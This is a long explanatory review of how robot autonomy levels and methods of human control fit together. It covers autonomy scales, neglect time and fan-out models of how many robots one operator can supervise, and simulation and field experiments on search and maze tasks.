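# Matching levels of robot autonomy to methods of control in human-robot interaction

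## Levels of autonomy, methods of control, and what a good fit means

Much of the research on human-robot interaction concerns robots that a person directs from a distance, such as those that search damaged buildings, inspect hazardous sites or explore other planets. Designers of these systems must decide how much the robot will do by itself and how the person will direct the rest. The level of robot autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting in a task the robot does without human input. The method of control covers the kind of command the person gives, the device used to give it, and the information the person receives in return.

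A designer can change a robot's level of autonomy without changing how people control it, or the reverse. An engineer may add route planning to a robot and keep the old joystick, or add a voice interface to a robot that can barely drive in a straight line. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Beer, Fisk and Rogers call a proper match between the two "essential". That is plausible, but testing it requires careful definitions of both terms and of what counts as a match.

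### One robot, five ways of directing it

A fire service might send a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser rangefinder into a building to look for people. The division of labour between operator and robot can change while the job stays the same. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, which proposes standard measures, concentrates on mobile-robot tasks because they can be done at any level of autonomy, from pure teleoperation to full autonomy.

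Teleoperation is continuous, direct control of a robot's movement from a distance. The operator watches video from the robot and uses a joystick to set its speed and direction, deciding every turn herself. She has to know where the robot is, which way its camera points, whether a doorway is wide enough and how delayed the video is. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) note in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that operators often find pure teleoperation difficult because of limited interfaces, and that intermittent and delayed communication makes it harder.

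In shared control, the person and the robot both control the same movement at the same time. In one version, safeguarding, the operator keeps most of the authority and the robot intervenes to prevent harm. In another, the robot combines the operator's commands with its own assessment of the surroundings. She still steers with the joystick and decides where to go, but she no longer has to judge the gap beside a door frame precisely. She now needs to know when the robot has altered her command. Otherwise, if it slows down, she may not be able to tell whether it is responding to a nearby wall or has a failing battery.

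With waypoints, the operator chooses the route by clicking a series of points on a map, which sends the robot a few coordinates. The robot drives from one point to the next, avoiding obstacles. The map must match the building and show the robot's position correctly. Between commands, the operator can do something else. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) draws the same contrast for workplaces: a teleoperated robot needs a person throughout the task, while a delivery robot can take orders at regular intervals.

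A named goal is coarser still. The operator sends "search the second floor" and the robot works out the route. She decides which floor comes first, and she has to know what the robot's software counts as the second floor, such as whether it includes the stairwell or rooms behind closed doors. Crandall and colleagues built a roughly similar scheme, called region of interest, in which automated planning and exploration generated the waypoints. Directing a robot by waypoints or goals is supervisory control, in which the person sets goals or plans, monitors, and steps in when needed.

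Under full autonomy, the operator sends no commands once the search has begun. Somebody must still decide whether to believe the robot's report that the floor is empty, and a list of the rooms it failed to enter is more useful for that decision than live video.

### The ten-level scale

Researchers have long tried to rank such arrangements. The best-known scale, by the engineer Tom Sheridan, runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Most of its ten steps concern who proposes, approves or vetoes a decision. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) proposes a scale for robots based on who does the sensing, planning and acting.

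| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | Person | Person | Person | The person does the whole task |
| 2. Teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | The robot helps to carry out the person's actions |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | The robot also intervenes, for example to avoid a collision |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Person | Robot | The person sets the plan and the robot carries it out |
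| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | Both produce plans and the person chooses |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The person watches and may step in with new goals |
| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot asks for help when it has difficulty |
| 8. Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot | The person gives an abstract goal |
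| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The person monitors continuously and can override |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot does the whole task |

The search robot would be at about level 2 under the joystick, 3 with collision avoidance, 4 with waypoints, 8 with a named goal and 10 when operating on its own. Two of the level names can mislead. Beer and colleagues use "shared control" to mean sharing plans, while two parties shaping one movement is closer to their "assisted teleoperation". Their "supervisory control" is also narrower than the usual sense, which covers most of the levels from 4 to 9. Levels 5, 6 and 7 have identical entries in all three columns and differ only in who chooses or who takes the initiative.

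### The objection to a single scale

A robot can rank high on an autonomy scale for one part of its job and low for another. The search robot may plan its own routes while a person does all the looking for casualties. *Autonomy*, a chapter of Goodrich and Schultz's online survey of the field, reports Miller and Parasuraman's view that such scales work best when applied to each subtask, and that a single figure for a whole job is an average. If the robot is at level 8 for driving and level 2 for looking, the average describes neither task. It also doesn't help in choosing the operator's controls, since a map suits the driving and direct command of the camera suits the looking.

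Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, go further and reject levels as a basis for design. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A capable robot under tight control and an incapable one under little control may both land near the middle of a single scale, though their problems are opposite. They also cite a US Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Department of Defense to drop the debate over levels because a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at the same time, and each divides the work between person and computer in its own way.

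The word itself is loose as well. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found a stated or implied definition of autonomy in only 235. Of those, 178 meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms:

- operational, or how little a human operator is involved;
- intentional, or how far the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally;
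- shared, where person and robot are both involved;
- non-deterministic, or how much of the behaviour nobody specified in advance;
- cognitive, such as reasoning and decision-making;
- physical, such as freedom of movement or a long-lasting energy supply.

Human and robot involvement can be treated as separate axes, so that more of one need not mean less of the other. A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm can both keep an operator busy, although the swarm does far more by itself. Kim and colleagues use this distinction to explain why one study found that autonomy raised trust and another found that it lowered trust. The first study seems to have varied human intervention, and the second the robot's cognitive abilities. Their explanation is an after-the-fact interpretation of two papers, not a test.

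Even careful coders disagree about which level of autonomy a robot has. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review from 2025, records separately who controls each function, which answers part of the objection. But it counts a robot as fully autonomous if a person only tells it to fetch food and the robot performs every action. On the ten-level scale, that is executive control, two levels below the top. The scale is still useful for labeling one function in one task. Comparing level numbers across studies is risky unless the studies also report who sensed, who planned and who acted.

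### The interaction scheme

Crandall and colleagues define their unit of design as an "interaction scheme", which pairs an autonomy with an interface, instead of ranking robots. Autonomy here is the computer control that lets the robot act for a time without a person, including the mapping from its sensors to its motors. The interface is the software at the person's end, which shows the world and the robot's state and sends instructions. They argue that the two "should be designed together" because both affect how long a person can leave the robot alone (its neglect time) and how long the person must then spend on it.

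How long an operator can look away from a robot depends on the command as well as on the robot. In one of their schemes, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turning left. However well it drives, a robot with that command needs a new one for the junction after that. In another scheme, she gave the robot a series of waypoints. These let it continue for longer without her, provided it can find its way to each one.

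### Three ways to get the pair wrong

The commands can be too fine or too coarse for what the robot can do, or the person can get too little feedback to supervise it. These are working categories for sorting the evidence, not an established taxonomy. They resemble three problems that Bradshaw and colleagues describe: under-reliance, over-trust, and capable machines that people do not understand well.

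Commands are too detailed when an operator steers a robot turn by turn even though it could plan the route itself. This takes up her attention with little benefit. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act autonomously, and a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The case also shows that fit depends on the stakes. Close control may have been worth the effort because a failure would have been so costly and no one could be sent to make repairs.

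Commands are too coarse when they rely on an ability the robot lacks. Crandall and colleagues encountered this problem in 2005 when they moved from simulation to a real robot in a condemned building. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so waypoints that the operator placed on the map did not always end up in the right place in the robot's frame of reference. Waypoints had outperformed junction-by-junction commands in the simulator. In the building, the robot still tolerated neglect better with waypoints, but it reached higher performance with junction commands. Poor localisation was a limitation of the robot of that time, but an operator faces the same problem when a newer robot fails to recognise a glass door.

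Poor feedback can undermine an otherwise good match between a robot's level of autonomy and its method of control. Suppose an operator tells a robot to search a floor, which it is able to do, but the display shows only a dot that has stopped moving. The operator cannot tell whether the robot is examining something or stuck. Researchers call this opacity. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that give people no way to predict or understand what they do, and they think the problem persists even when capability and freedom are balanced.

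### What would show that fit matters

Beer and colleagues support their claim about the proper match with two simulation studies by David Kaber and co-workers. In one, Kaber's team attributed poor performance in a teleoperated handling task to the operators' difficulty with a SpaceBall, a motion-input device. In the other, mental workload was high when analysis and decision-making were automated, which the team attributed to the visual and attentional demands of the interface. Both findings are reasons to avoid bad interfaces, but a bad interface might do the same damage at every level of autonomy, in which case the problem would not be a poor match between the interface and the level of autonomy.

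Fit matters only if the effect of more autonomy depends on the method of control. An experiment needs at least four conditions to show this. The figures below are invented averages for the number of rooms searched in twenty minutes.

| Invented data | Robot only follows movement commands | Robot plans its own routes |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 10 | 11 |
| Goals on a map | 4 | 17 |

With the joystick, more autonomy adds one room. With goals on a map it adds thirteen, because the less capable robot drives straight at each goal and stops at the first wall. The measure of fit is the difference between the two gains:

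(17 − 4) − (11 − 10) = 12 rooms.

Statisticians call this an interaction, a term unrelated to the "interaction" in "human-robot interaction." If the map row were 13 and 14, the difference would be zero. The map would then add three rooms with either robot, and a designer could choose the robot and the controls separately.

A laboratory that ran only the top-left and bottom-right conditions would find a gain of seven rooms for the new system over the old one, but could not tell whether the robot, the map or the combination had produced it. Leaving out the other two conditions is understandable, because few people would build a robot that takes map goals but cannot get round a wall. A fairer experiment would use milder contrasts and keep the display the same in all four conditions, so that a change of command does not also improve the feedback unnoticed. It would also need enough operators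 to separate the twelve rooms from ordinary differences in skill, and enough rooms that the best teams do not run out, since that ceiling alone can distort the pattern.

### Measuring the person's side

The number of rooms searched does not show whether an operator finished exhausted. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task, and researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. The questionnaire is inexpensive and does not interrupt the work, but the ratings depend on memory and on how each person uses the scale.

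Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. A common way to test it is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator where the robot is, why it has stopped and which room it will enter. The right questions probably change with the level of autonomy. Beer and colleagues hypothesize that at low levels an operator mainly needs to know the robot's location, the obstacles ahead and the meaning of its sensor data, whereas at high levels she needs something closer to the knowledge teammates have of each other's status. If they are right, questions about obstacles could underestimate the awareness of someone supervising a highly autonomous robot.

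The secondary-task method gives the operator something else to do alongside the robot. In its usual form, her score on the extra task indicates how much attention the robot leaves free. Crandall and colleagues turned it round and used the extra task to force people to neglect the robot. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. A student worked with a robot for as long as he or she liked, then clicked a button, and the software locked that robot away: for 10 seconds under joystick control, for 5 to 30 seconds with junction commands and for 10 to 60 seconds with waypoints. Meanwhile the student directed a second robot or did two-digit sums. (In the condemned building, the extra task was Tetris.)

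Throughout, the software compared the robot's progress with the best it could have made. If D(t) is the length of the shortest path to the goal at time t, and the top speed is 30 inches per second, then performance over a short interval Δt is

[D(t) − D(t + Δt)] / (30 × Δt).

A value of 1 means full speed along the best route, 0 means no progress, and a negative value means that the robot is moving away from its goal. Plotting the values against time since the student left shows how quickly the robot's performance declines, and plotting them against time since the student returned shows how quickly it recovers. Crandall and colleagues warn that such curves apply only to the kind of operators who produced them, in this case computer science and engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots. They also did not examine how a different secondary task would change the recovery. Arithmetic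 makes different demands than a radio conversation with a fire crew, and an operator may need longer to resume controlling the robot after such a conversation.

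## Models of how many robots one person can manage

An operator who can leave one robot alone for half a minute could spend that time directing another. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once. Crandall and colleagues estimate it from measurements on a single robot, which takes less work than running trials with teams of every size. The estimate depends on the robot's autonomy and the method of control.

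### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore its performance. Together they make up the robot's neglect tolerance.

Suppose a search team has n identical robots and the operator visits them in turn. After leaving one robot, she spends IT on each of the other n − 1 before she gets back to it. The robot will still be performing acceptably if

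(n − 1) × IT ≤ NT.

Rearranging gives the largest team she can manage:

fan-out = 1 + NT / IT.

The ratio of neglect time to interaction time is the number of other robots the operator can visit during one neglect period, and the 1 is the robot she has just left. With a neglect time of 30 seconds and an interaction time of 10 seconds, she can make three visits, so the fan-out is 4. With a fifth robot, each would have to wait 40 seconds, which is longer than the neglect time.

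In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, expressed the same relationship through "robot attention demand", the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT).

Here the robot takes 10/40, or a quarter, of the operator's attention, and the fan-out is the reciprocal, 4. A robot under joystick control has almost no neglect time, so it takes nearly all of the operator's attention and the fan-out stays close to 1.

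### How more autonomy can reduce capacity

An engineer now adds a route planner that lets each robot run for 60 seconds unaided. The operator has to mark out an area, exclude the rooms she does not want searched and check the proposed route, which takes her 30 seconds. The fan-out is 1 + 60/30 = 3, so she can manage three robots instead of four, even though neglect time has doubled. To keep all four, she would have to give the new instructions in 20 seconds or less.

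The two other combinations show what the planner could have done.

| Fan-out (invented times) | Original robot, 30 s neglect | Robot with planner, 60 s neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Quick commands, 10 s | 4 | 7 |
| Slow commands, 30 s | 2 | 3 |

The planner lets one person manage three more robots when commands are quick and one more when they are slow. By the measure of fit introduced earlier, the difference is (7 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 2 robots. This result follows from the form of the equation, because dividing by interaction time guarantees that extra neglect time adds more robots when commands are quick. The model therefore explains why autonomy and control might have to fit each other, but an experiment is needed to show that they do.

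Olsen and Goodrich give a more extreme example. A robot might accept instructions in predicate logic, a formal notation for stating facts and rules, and then reason and act alone for a long time. Writing those instructions could take so much effort that the robot would need more attention overall. They also point out that an easy way to raise neglect time is to slow the robot down. The robot then takes longer to reach the next wall, so the operator can ignore it for longer. But a search for casualties would also take longer, so a higher fan-out does not necessarily mean a better result.

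### From performance curves to two times

Neglect time and interaction time come from the two performance curves described earlier. Crandall and colleagues call the curve showing how performance declines during neglect a neglect-impact curve. It drops almost vertically for a teleoperated robot and is flat for a fully autonomous one, although in 2005 they drew the flat curve at a lower level because autonomous robots of the time could do less. Most schemes fall between these two, and clutter or frequent junctions make the decline steeper.

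The interface-efficiency curve shows how a robot's performance recovers after the operator turns back to it. Performance may keep falling for a few seconds while she works out what the robot is doing, a period Crandall and colleagues call the switching interval. The curve rises once she starts giving useful commands.

Setting a minimum acceptable performance makes it possible to read neglect time and interaction time from the curves. On a scale where 1 means full speed along the best route, an imaginary robot's performance is 0.85 when the operator leaves and falls by 0.01 per second. When she returns, she needs five seconds to understand the situation, and then her commands raise performance by 0.07 per second. To keep performance from falling below 0.50, she must return after 30 seconds, when it is 0.55. It drops to 0.50 by the time she understands the situation, and her commands bring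 it back to 0.85 in another five seconds. Neglect time is therefore 30 seconds, interaction time is 10 seconds, and the fan-out is 4.

If the operator accepts performance as low as 0.20, she can stay away for 60 seconds. Each visit then takes about 14 seconds because there is more performance to recover, and the fan-out rises to 5 with the same robot and controls. But average performance per robot drops from about 0.68 to 0.53, so five robots get about as much done as four did before.

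For this reason, Crandall and colleagues search for the thresholds and interaction schemes that give the highest sum of the robots' average performances, rather than simply for the largest possible team. They consider only teams that one person has time to service.

### Counting the robots that are working

In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a slightly different formula:

fan-out = AT / IT.

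Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it stops or receives another one. It differs from neglect time because a robot may be working while the operator is still watching or instructing it. If O is the fraction of interaction time during which the robot is also active, then

AT = O × IT + NT,

and dividing by IT gives

fan-out = O + NT / IT.

When the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the two formulas agree. Olsen and Wood's example is a car, which is almost always moving while the driver steers. Its neglect time is close to zero, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is zero, but it may then run for months.

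With 30 seconds of neglect and 10 seconds of interaction, the fan-out is 3 instead of 4 if each robot stands still during instruction. The operator still manages four robots, but the formula that gives 3 counts only the robots at work, which excludes the one she is instructing.

Olsen and Wood preferred activity time because their first attempts to measure neglect time, made without a user, gave results that were consistently too high. They had given simulated robots random positions and goals and timed them until they got stuck. Real users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early, or set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones.

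Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes in a test of the formula. Each person had 18 simulated robots and dragged goal markers around a maze to find ten targets. The controls stayed the same while the robots' abilities changed.

| Robot in the simulated maze | Average number active | Activity time | Activity time ÷ number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
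| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The last column is their estimate of interaction effort. It did not differ significantly between robots, which they took as support for the formula. This support is weaker than it looks, because the average number of active robots must equal the rate at which people issue commands multiplied by the average activity time that each command starts. Dividing activity time by that number therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the robots are like. The result does show that as the robots improved, people kept issuing commands at about the same rate, so each command produced more work.

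Another race, with a different group, used a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll. The average number of active robots fell from 1.46 to 1.12 for the simplest robot and from 5.11 to 3.97 for the planning robot. The absolute loss was larger for the more capable robot, but the proportional loss was nearly the same, at a little over a fifth. This is evidence that interface and autonomy have to fit each other if absolute losses matter to the designer, but not if proportional losses do.

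Designers still use this formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes for a study. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, manual control about 38, and a take-off after charging about 5. The formula gives five drones if every interaction is a replanning, and about ten if the three kinds are weighted by how often they occurred. With a fleet sized for the average, an operator could still fall behind when several routes in a row need replanning.

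### Teams of unlike robots

A fire service may own one robot that takes junction commands and another that takes waypoints. Crandall and colleagues call a mixed team feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the rest. In symbols, for every robot i in the team,

NTᵢ ≥ the sum of ITⱼ over all the other robots j.

With identical robots, this becomes the condition used to derive fan-out. The table applies it to three imaginary ones.

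| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time the other two need | Feasible for this robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction commands | 20 s | 5 s | 45 s | No |
| B: waypoints | 60 s | 15 s | 35 s | Yes |
| C: named areas | 120 s | 30 s | 20 s | Yes |

Although each of these robots has a fan-out of 5 in a team of its own kind, one operator cannot manage the three together. Their combined attention demand is only 60 percent, so she has enough time in total, but robot A cannot wait while she spends half a minute explaining an area to robot C. One slow method of control can make a team unworkable even if the robot that uses it rarely needs attention.

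If better controls cut C's interaction time to 15 seconds, the team would still fail the test, because B and C together need 30 seconds and A can wait only 20. But the operator could visit A twice in each round, in the order A, B, A, C. Then A would never wait more than 15 seconds, and B and C would each wait 25 seconds. The test assumes one visit per robot per round, so it can reject a team that an operator could handle.

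### Waiting and switching

The basic formula also assumes that robots need help at convenient times. In practice, two may get stuck together, or one may stop without the operator noticing. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, discuss a correction by Cummings and co-workers that adds waiting time (WT):

fan-out = 1 + NT / (IT + WT).

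Five seconds of waiting reduces the original search robot's fan-out from 4 to 1 + 30/15 = 3. It reduces the fan-out of the robot with the planner and slow commands from 3 to 1 + 60/35, or about 2.7, so one person can manage two of these robots.

Robots wait longer for the operator in larger teams, so a waiting time measured with two robots will probably be too low for eight. The robots in *Reverse to Advance* (2026) practise manipulation tasks and occasionally need a person to step in. In the most demanding task, a robot needed 42 seconds of intervention for 1,365 seconds of running time. Calculated from this single-robot data, ten such robots would keep one operator busy 30.8 percent of the time. The paper warns that this average does not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot may wait. If the requests came at random, more than a quarter would arrive while the operator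 was helping another robot.

Switching attention takes time as well. Let S be the time needed to decide which robot to visit next. The operator pays it before each of the other n − 1 visits and again before returning to the robot she started with, so the condition becomes

(n − 1) × (IT + S) + S ≤ NT,

which gives a fan-out of (NT + IT) / (IT + S). When S is zero, this is the original formula.

Software could reduce S by choosing the next robot for the operator, but Olsen and Goodrich describe how this can go wrong. A fixed rotation may show her a robot that is working well while another needs help. An automatic alert based on lack of progress may keep sending her to a robot that she should abandon because its wheel is broken. Even when the software chooses well, she must still work out what has happened to the robot and why it needs her. They suspect that this step, which they call context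 acquisition, limits fan-out more than any other, regardless of what the robots can do.

Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) likewise object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the neglect tolerance model assumes ideal conditions. False alarms violate this assumption because each one uses up an operator's visit without improving any robot's performance.

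Crandall and Cummings tested how well the formulas predict the best team size. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that had to carry objects out of a maze within eight minutes. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, but teams of six and eight left more robots behind when time ran out. Overall, the best size was between four and six.

The basic formula's predictions depended on the size of the team that supplied the measurements. Data from six- and eight-robot teams gave predictions in the right range, while data from smaller teams gave predictions that were too low. People with only two robots had time to change routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, and each intervention ended a neglect period early. People with eight left them to reach their goals, which also tended to be farther away. Adding waiting time to the formula made the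 predictions more consistent, though still too low. The robots and the interface were the same in every condition, so measured neglect time must partly depend on how the operator chooses to divide attention.

### What the operator believes about the robot

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds that choice into the model. It replaces neglect time with how long the robot can run unaided and how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, called the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

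The search robot with the planner and quick commands can run for 60 seconds and needs 10-second visits, so its potential fan-out is 7. An operator who trusts it for only 30 seconds will keep coming back early and manage four. Another operator has seven of these robots and believes that each can run for 90 seconds. Every robot then stands idle for 30 seconds in each 100-second cycle, and on average only about five are working. Yet the older formula gives 7 for the cautious operator if it uses the robot's true ability, and 10 for the optimistic one if it uses the time she actually stays away. (These sums use the older formula to illustrate the mismatch and do not reproduce the 2025 model.)

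*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) presents two simulated escape rooms for studying such mismatches. In the simpler one, a player sends robots to fetch lettered keys and open locks before time runs out. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone. The screen then hides the robot's actual progress and shows a path and a countdown based on the estimate. Robots travel in straight lines at known speeds, so the researchers can calculate exactly how long each could have continued alone. The software also records how many robots are active each second, which gives the measured fan-out.

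The second version adds walls, moving traffic, task queues and messages from the robots. Traffic makes the robots' running time harder to know. When a player interrupts a robot, the researchers estimate its running time by adding the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path without detours.

In their validation study, Perkins and colleagues found that the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, as the new model predicted, and that the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage in a new test setting with more uncertainty. After calibration for measurement error, the new model's predictions stayed within an upper bound, which the older models lack. In a doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability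 of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), Perkins reports better predictions across three successive experiments and concludes that scale depends on how well the person's attention matches the robot's capability, not on autonomy alone.

This result is useful to designers because it suggests that a clearer display could raise fan-out without any change to the robot. However, the same small group developed the model and ran the tests. Players in the simpler escape room had to state an estimate and then saw a countdown based on it, whereas an operator in a burning building may never form a definite estimate. The simulations also count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key adds to the measured fan-out.

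An operator can also manage more robots by commanding several at once. If a 10-second command can direct a group of four, and each group can then run unattended for 30 seconds, the basic formula allows four groups, or 16 robots. Perkins extends the new model to this kind of control and finds that group commands are necessary for large teams but make it harder to observe and direct individual robots. The operator may see that a group has covered most of a floor without noticing that one robot is trapped behind a door. If she does notice, she needs a way to select that robot, and must then control it individually, which the group command was meant to avoid.

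### When it is better to wait

In all the models so far, a robot's performance stays level or falls while the operator neglects it, so returning early may waste her time but will not harm the robot's performance. This is not always true of swarms, which are large groups of robots that coordinate by each following simple rules about their neighbours. If an operator wants to change the goal while the robots are still rearranging themselves, they may reach the new goal sooner if she waits before sending the command.

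The total time from when she wants the change is

waiting time + time to reach the new goal from the swarm's state after the wait.

If the swarm is passing through an awkward arrangement, a short delay may let it reach one from which it can get to the new goal much faster. Waiting 5 seconds is worthwhile if it shortens the move by 12. Researchers call this benefit of waiting neglect benevolence.

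*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can learn when to wait before giving a swarm a command. Participants redirected a simulated swarm from one shape to another and learned to time their commands close to the best possible moment. Displaying the swarm's consensus variables, the quantities on which its members were converging, could improve their performance. A good method of control for a swarm therefore includes information about when a command will work well, which neither neglect time nor interaction time measures.

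### Independent tasks and a steady world

Fan-out calculations usually assume that robots work independently. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Two search robots that meet in a narrow corridor break this assumption. Sometimes a lack of independence helps the operator. In one of their studies, when any robot could collect any goal, people spread the robots out and finished the harder mazes faster than predicted.

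Extra robots may also have nothing useful to do, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation. If only two casualties remain and the team knows where they are, a third robot adds nothing, however much attention the operator can spare. Robots that all start at the same entrance may block one another. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo identify task saturation as a limit on teams with several operators too, so adding people does not remove the problem.

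The calculations also assume that conditions stay roughly the same, because they use average performance over one cycle of neglect and interaction to represent the whole mission. In a fire, smoke may spoil the robots' laser readings halfway through a search and shorten their neglect times. A team of four that was manageable at the start would then be too large.

Even in a stable building, an average neglect time can be a poor guide to when the operator should return. If a robot lasts 30 seconds on average, but sometimes 15 and sometimes 45, an operator who returns after 30 seconds may be too late about half the time. Crandall and colleagues suggest that some designers might set the threshold differently, for example by requiring 90 percent confidence that the robot will not fail. If the operator can be that confident for only the first 15 seconds, and each visit takes 10 seconds, she can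 manage two robots instead of four.

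## Experiments that compare whole combinations of autonomy and control

A search team choosing between two complete systems, one steered with a joystick and one that takes waypoints on a map, can compare them most directly by having operators use both. Three research groups published experiments of this kind between 2005 and 2010, nearly all in simulation. Because the experiments used human operators, the results include behaviour that the models of fan-out leave out, such as overlooking a stopped robot or inventing a strategy the designers had not planned for.

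### Joystick, junctions and waypoints

In their maze study, Crandall and colleagues made forty students neglect their robots and compared control by joystick, junction commands and waypoints. Even the joystick scheme was shared control, because the robot avoided obstacles by itself. Under junction commands, students could also give small orders, such as telling the robot to spin on the spot.

Each student used two of the schemes, in three ten-minute test sessions. This produced 15 sessions with the joystick, 48 with junction commands and 57 with waypoints. The sessions took place in 20 mazes. The software rated the complexity of the robot's surroundings from 0 to 1, based on the clutter and the number of branching corridors.

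At a complexity of 0.35, joystick robots recovered fastest when a student returned to them. Junction robots reached about the same peak, but more slowly. Waypoint robots peaked lower, although their measured peak is too low because students often left before the robot reached its best performance. When left alone, however, waypoint robots did best. After 30 seconds, they were still working at about 40 percent of capacity, while joystick and junction robots were at or near zero.

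Crandall and colleagues also estimated how much attention an operator had to give a robot under each scheme to keep its average performance at about 0.30. The joystick required almost constant attention, and junction commands required much more than waypoints did. Waypoints were the best of the three in the simulator for someone with other work to do.

The results of the test in the condemned building were less clear. Eight college students directed a Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot with a camera, a laser rangefinder and sonar, through a simple layout and a cluttered one, using only junction commands and waypoints. In both layouts, the robot tolerated neglect better with waypoints but performed better with junction commands, so a designer would have to decide whether the operator's time or the robot's progress mattered more.

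Crandall and colleagues attribute most of the change to poor localisation. This is reasonable, but they did not repeat the test with better localisation. The participants and tasks also differed. The eight students in the building had already driven the robot with a similar interface, whereas the forty people in the simulator had no experience, and the two groups had different secondary tasks. With so few people, the study is better evidence that a ranking can change outside the simulator than that localisation alone changed it.

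### Three robots and an unexpected strategy

Crandall and colleagues next tested whether measurements of single robots could predict a team's results. Thirteen volunteers, aged from 13 to over 50, each spent six five-minute sessions exploring a simulated world and looking for goals. They used junction commands in some sessions, and in others the region-of-interest scheme, in which the robot planned its own route to an area. The researchers used the resulting performance curves to predict how quickly one person could finish a task with each of the four possible teams of three robots, from three junction robots to three region robots.

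Another 24 people then managed the teams. Three goals were present at any time. Whenever a robot collected one, another appeared, and the session ended after nine goals. The researchers obtained 9 to 15 runs for each team at each of three levels of complexity.

In the simpler worlds, the predicted and actual times were close. In the most complex world, which had the most dead ends, teams with two or three junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. The model assumed that people would guide each robot to its own goal, visiting the robots in turn. When they had too much work, people instead spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored robots in areas without goals. The researchers compare this strategy to zone defence in team sports. The strategy was possible only because any robot could collect any goal.

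The model ranked the four teams in almost the same order as the experiment did, which is enough for a designer who only needs to pick the best one. It also gave some warning of its failures, because in the cases it got wrong, it had predicted that two robots would achieve as much as three, a sign that the third was more than the operator could handle. But the agreement in the simpler worlds is weak support for the model, because Crandall and colleagues say that the data were not statistically significant, and a small study can easily miss a real gap between prediction and result.

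*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), a later discussion of the same study, describes a change in people's management style. They began by attending to robots one at a time and ended by managing the group. An interface designed only for the first style would make the second awkward, since the operator would still have to select and instruct every robot separately.

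### Noticing that a robot has stopped

Goodrich and colleagues report three further experiments, each on a different part of the problem. All three used simulated robots, although the researchers had checked that the behaviours also worked on physical robots.

In one experiment, 16 people guided a robot through a maze to a series of goals while solving as many two-digit arithmetic problems as they could. They drove it either by teleoperation or by placing waypoints. The robot occasionally got stuck and needed help. In only half of the conditions, an alarm sounded and an icon flashed when this happened. The researchers measured how long the robot stood still, either because it was stuck or because it had reached its last waypoint.

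Robots stood still significantly longer under waypoint control than under teleoperation, but only when there was no alarm. This is probably because a person who is steering sees at once that the robot has stopped responding, while a person who has placed waypoints has turned to the arithmetic. The delays averaged no more than about three seconds, but participants had only one robot and a complete map of the maze in front of them. An operator with several robots in a smoke-filled building could take much longer to notice.

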